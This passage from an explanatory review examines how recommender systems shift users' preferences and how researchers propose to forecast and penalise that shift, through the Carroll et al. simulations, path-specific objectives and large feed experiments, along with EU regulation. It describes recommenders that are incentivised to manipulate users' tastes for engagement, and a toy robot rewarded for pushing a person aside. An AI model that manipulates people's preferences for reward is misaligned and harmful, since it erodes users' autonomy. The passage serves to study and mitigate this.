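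The proposal does not define "compulsive or excessive", and it covers daily streaks in language-learning apps as well as in games. Ruth's tutor could therefore fall under the same rule as her casino game. That would be a serious fault in a ban, but it matters less for an off switch, because people who find streaks helpful can leave them on.

Some members of the European Parliament think an off switch is too weak. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called it a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly agrees to them. They have a good argument, because an opt-in lets Ruth decide before the feature begins to affect her rather than after. But an opt-in would protect her less if the company could keep asking until she gave in.

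The proposal is a long way from becoming law. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force. A separate proposal would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the largest cases. National courts and authorities could also order companies to disclose how they designed their interfaces and what effects those interfaces have, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026). That power would be most useful for dealing with changes in preferences if the companies had measured those changes.

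## How could designers measure and limit the preference change their systems cause?

Researchers have proposed ways to forecast and limit changes in preferences, but they have tested them mainly on simulated users.

### A science of preference

In 2022 Franklin and colleagues called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how preferences change. Behavioural scientists already have detailed models of how to change what people do. They often defend using these models by arguing that they only influence behaviour and leave every option open. Franklin and colleagues object that behaviour can create new preferences, so changing what people do may also change what they want.

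Their causal framework has four parts: choice architecture, capability, preference and behaviour. Choice architecture is the environment in which people act, including page layout, available time and what others around them do. Capability covers physical and psychological skills, such as knowledge, attention and willpower. Choice architecture affects capability, and both affect preference. Behaviour affects and responds to the other three parts. For example, autoplay starts another clip and Ruth watches it. After months of this, she is out of practice at following a long film, so she finds documentaries tiring and likes them less. Her viewing also changes what the platform offers her next.

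Franklin and colleagues ask for experiments and simulations in which preference is the main outcome. They think company researchers, who have the data and can change an interface quickly, could do some of this work. But they want such research to follow ethical and legal rules for experiments on people, even when its purpose is commercial.

The main objection to the framework is that it defines preference too broadly. Its definition covers any mental process, conscious or automatic, that "brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something". If Ruth likes a clip more because she is in a good mood, then by this definition her preference has changed, and it changes back when the mood passes. An experiment using it would nearly always find preference change. Capability and preference are also hard to separate. If Ruth stops finishing documentaries, she may like them less or find them harder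 to follow, and each could cause the other. The framework doesn't specify how strong or how fast any of these effects are, so it can fit almost any result.

Researchers could keep the broad definition if they reported separately what people pick quickly, how they rank options after thinking, and what they choose weeks later. The framework is also a useful checklist of what to hold constant in experiments on preferences.

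### Forecasting the change before launch

In the same year, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it.

They begin by training a model on records of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. The records don't contain preferences, so the researchers have to assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. If u represents a user's current preferences and x an item, the probability that she chooses x is proportional to

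(how common x is in the list) × e^(β u·x)

Here u·x is how engaging she finds the item, and β is how consistently she picks what she prefers. If β is 0, her preferences don't affect her choice. Training adjusts the model's estimates of people's preferences until the rule predicts the choices they made.

Designers can then simulate the new recommender. It shows a list to a simulated Ruth, and the model predicts her choice, adds it to her record and updates its estimate of her preferences. Repeating this many times gives a range of ways her preferences might develop.

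The designers then compare these forecasts with "safe shifts", changes they have little reason to worry about. Carroll and colleagues use two. In one, Ruth keeps her initial preferences. In the other, which they call a "natural" shift, her preferences develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random. They take the items she would choose under the new recommender and calculate how much less engaging she would find them if she had the safe preferences instead.

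Finally, they train the recommender to maximise

E + E_initial + E_random

where E is engagement by the preferences the user comes to have, and the other two terms score the same items by the two sets of safe preferences. This is the same as

3E − (E − E_initial) − (E − E_random)

so the recommender loses points when its engagement depends on having changed the user. Suppose a year of car-park clips would score 9 by the tastes it gives Ruth, 1 by her January tastes and 2 by the tastes a random feed would give her. A year of documentaries would score 6, 7 and 5. A recommender that maximises engagement alone shows the clips, at 9 against 6, but the penalised one shows the documentaries, at 18 against 12.

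### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences to check the estimates. These users adapted their preferences to the content they expected to see, somewhat like Elster's fox. Certain preferences also made their choices more predictable, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users toward those preferences.

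The researchers trained and checked the user model on 10,000 trajectories, or interaction histories, of ten steps each. They first tested the penalty without this model, training the recommenders directly on the simulated users and scoring the recommenders with full knowledge of how those users change. The table shows average totals over 1,000 trajectories.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Combined score |
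|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but users would have found the content worthless by either set of safe preferences. The penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Engagement therefore fell by about 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the combined score, so its higher score shows that the penalty works as designed, but not that users would be better off.

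A real company would not know how its users change, so it would have to rely on the learned model. Carroll and colleagues used that model to train and score the long-horizon recommenders. The unpenalised recommender had an estimated combined score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36, while the penalised one had an estimated score of 15.15 and a true score of 15.52. The estimates ranked the two correctly, but the unpenalised recommender's estimate was more than double its true score, so a designer who approved any recommender scoring above 5 would have released it.

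The results also depend on the assumed choice rule. When the researchers deliberately used a somewhat wrong rule, the estimates remained fairly accurate, and the researchers could detect the mistake because the rule predicted users' choices less well. A company could run the same check on real data, but the check would miss a wrong rule that predicted choices as well as the correct one, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

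The "natural" shift is also questionable, because if most of a platform's videos are arguments, a random feed will mostly show Ruth arguments. Carroll and colleagues also accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless changes. For example, a tutor trained this way might avoid teaching Ruth to love Italian.

Kanwal and Tran's proposed influence budget would need the same kind of forecasts. They suggest that safeguards should depend on how much influence a system has. A personal assistant that someone talks to every day probably needs a model of her changing preferences, but an app she uses once may not.

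### Removing the reward for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove a system's incentive to change people, but does not limit how much they change. The paper calls part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and if deliberate influence can easily harm it. Preferences are an example.

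Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push him into a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes him. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action as if the person stayed where he is. The short path is then worth nothing, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the short path, because it can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

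Ordinary training chooses an action a to maximise U(a, Z_a), where U is the total reward and Z_a is the delicate state that results from the action. A path-specific objective uses

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the delicate state that would have resulted from a default action ā. The system still gets credit for everything else the action achieves, such as earning a user's loyalty with good recommendations.

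This removes the influence incentive from the earlier example, in which changing the user's tastes produced 180 clicks over 30 days instead of 150. If the system scores the unfamiliar content as though her tastes had stayed the same, it predicts only 2 clicks a day, or 60 in total, so it doesn't change her tastes.

But the system can still change Ruth as a side effect. Suppose the video that interests her most today would also make her more extreme. The system will show it to her because it interests her now, even if it gets no reward for changing her. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. They doubt that anyone could prove this about people's preferences.

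Their own simulation used Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender and treated users' interests as delicate. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in those interests with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some change, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they showed users the same topics more often.

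Designers also have to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Experiments generally can't show this beyond a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a recommender that the designers trust, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assuming that preferences don't change. These choices can cause the same problem as the natural-shifts reward, which pushed Derek into a life as a poet that he hated.

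A designer could combine a path-specific objective, which removes the incentive to influence people, with Carroll and colleagues' penalty, which also discourages influence that happens as a side effect. Both fail if the model of how people change is badly wrong.

### What companies could use now

Companies can take some precautions without modelling how preferences change, such as ranking content by what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred feeds based on an interview about their wishes 48 per cent of the time and the baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. People who specified their wishes through a structured manual process showed no clear preference for the resulting feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), the feeds that young adults made for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising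 feed even less than random feeds did. The young adults' feeds also contained a similar amount of content from the other political side, which is reassuring because the Twitter audit suggested that stated preferences might favour content people already agree with.

Designers could also rank posts by broad values, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) does with people's own Twitter feeds. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that these values are relatively persistent, so they may be harder for a feed to change than a taste for particular topics.

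Stated preferences can still change under a platform's influence, so the platform could keep a dated copy of the preferences Ruth stated in January and show it to her when her feed differs greatly from them. She could then decide whether she had changed her mind or drifted without meaning to.

Many platforms already offer controls such as "not interested" buttons, but people rarely use them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested whether reminders would help. They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people, as they watch, what they want to see more of or avoid. It then steers the recommender by simulating viewing behaviour, and adds or removes videos directly. For ten days, eight people used this version and seven used a version without reminders, in which they refined their preferences only if they chose to. People with reminders refined their preferences 11.5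 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of feeds in the group with reminders and 20.3 per cent in the other group.

Barua and colleagues call these results suggestive because the study had only 15 participants, all recruited from a university. Participants mostly asked for particular topics and seldom addressed compulsive use or the pace of the videos. The extension also suggests preferences based on what people have been watching, so it could influence the preferences it is supposed to record.

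Companies can change how they rank posts without losing much engagement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives ran on Facebook, X and Reddit, and made changes such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. On average, they reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, so a feed that improves political attitudes may be less pleasant to use.

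Stray and colleagues call the reduction in hostility sustainable because a platform could run these algorithms indefinitely. But they conducted their final survey while the algorithms were still running, so the study doesn't show whether the reduction would last after a platform turned them off.

A company can also keep a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on an older or simpler version while everyone else gets the new one. The company needs to maintain this group for a long time because effects can keep growing for months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of showing more or fewer adverts could more than double between two months and a year. YouTube tested more varied recommendations for over four months, and the resulting increase in daily viewers kept growing.

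Long tests are expensive, so *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, 2026) estimates long-term effects from shorter tests by combining groups of users who start at different times. Suppose one random group gets a new feed in January and another in March. If they behave differently in the same week of April, the difference probably comes from how long they have used the feed rather than the season. Simionato fits a curve to such results to estimate where the effect will level off, which works only if the effect keeps following that curve.

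Simionato also warns that a change can look harmless in the long run because the people it drove away are no longer counted. Their departure could also be mistaken for preference change. If everyone who hates arguments leaves the platform, the average remaining user will like arguments more, even though nobody's taste has changed.

Comparing users with a holdout group usually shows differences in behaviour. To learn about preferences, a company could also give both groups the same neutral choice test every few months.

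### A study that could detect lasting change

A convincing study would combine features that have mostly appeared in separate experiments. Researchers could recruit people willing to use either of two feeds and begin by giving them a neutral choice test away from the platform. The test would repeat some choices to measure how often people contradict themselves. Participants would also say in advance which changes in their tastes they would welcome.

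The researchers would then randomly assign people to the platform's usual feed or an alternative for six months. A larger study with four groups could also vary autoplay separately from the ranking, to find out whether the algorithm or the interface causes any change. Kanwal and Tran make the same distinction in their model.

After six months, everyone would repeat the test, stop using the platform for a month, and take the test again. For the next five months, both groups would use the same plain feed with new accounts. They would need new accounts because people who had used X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. If everyone returned to the usual feed instead, the alternative group would start to change as well, and the difference could shrink even if no preference had faded.

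The results might look like these invented figures, which show the percentage of choices in which people pick a clip over a documentary.

| Time of test | Usual feed | Alternative feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| After six months of use | 52 | 42 | 10 |
| After a month without the platform | 49 | 41 | 8 |
| Five months later | 46 | 40 | 6 |

In this example, the usual feed shifted choices by 10 percentage points, and 6 points of that shift remained six months later. Separate tests of knowledge and of how well people follow long films would help show whether they had learned something or lost a skill.

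The study would need about 1,570 people in each group at the final test to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, 22 per cent as many. If a similar share stayed to the end, each group in the proposed study would need to start with about 7,000 people. Paying people to finish would help, especially if more people dropped out of one group because its feed was unpleasant.

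Some people would also ignore their assigned feed. Comparing only those who used it would undo the randomisation, because they may differ from those who didn't. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, some users assigned to see a reminder video never saw it, so the paper uses the random assignment to estimate the video's effect on those who did. For example, if a feed shifts choices by an average of 5 points across everyone assigned to it, but only half of them use it, its effect on those who use it is about 10 points, as long as being assigned to it doesn't affect the rest.

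Even this study would miss changes that take several years. It could also be unethical if researchers had good reason to think one feed was harmful. They could reduce that concern by using a feed that people already have, getting their consent, and letting them leave the study.

### Access to platforms

Platforms could run this study far more easily than anyone else because they can assign millions of people to different feeds and they know what each person saw. But they have a reason to avoid it, since evidence that a product changed people's preferences could help future plaintiffs.

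Browser extensions let outsiders do part of the work without a platform's permission. Stray and colleagues used one to record 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million actions, such as likes and shares. But their extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. It also could not show how creators or users' friends would respond if a platform changed the feed for everyone.

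The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. With only viewing records, they would have no comparison group, the same problem Rystrøm had with Amazon's ratings. Records of the platforms' own randomised tests would be more useful, especially tests that lasted for months. Most of those tests probably measured engagement rather than preferences, so researchers would also need permission to add a neutral choice test or to contact the people who took part. Viewing histories can reveal someone's politics, health or sexuality, so platforms have a legitimate reason to restrict access to individual records, but less reason to withhold the average results for each group.
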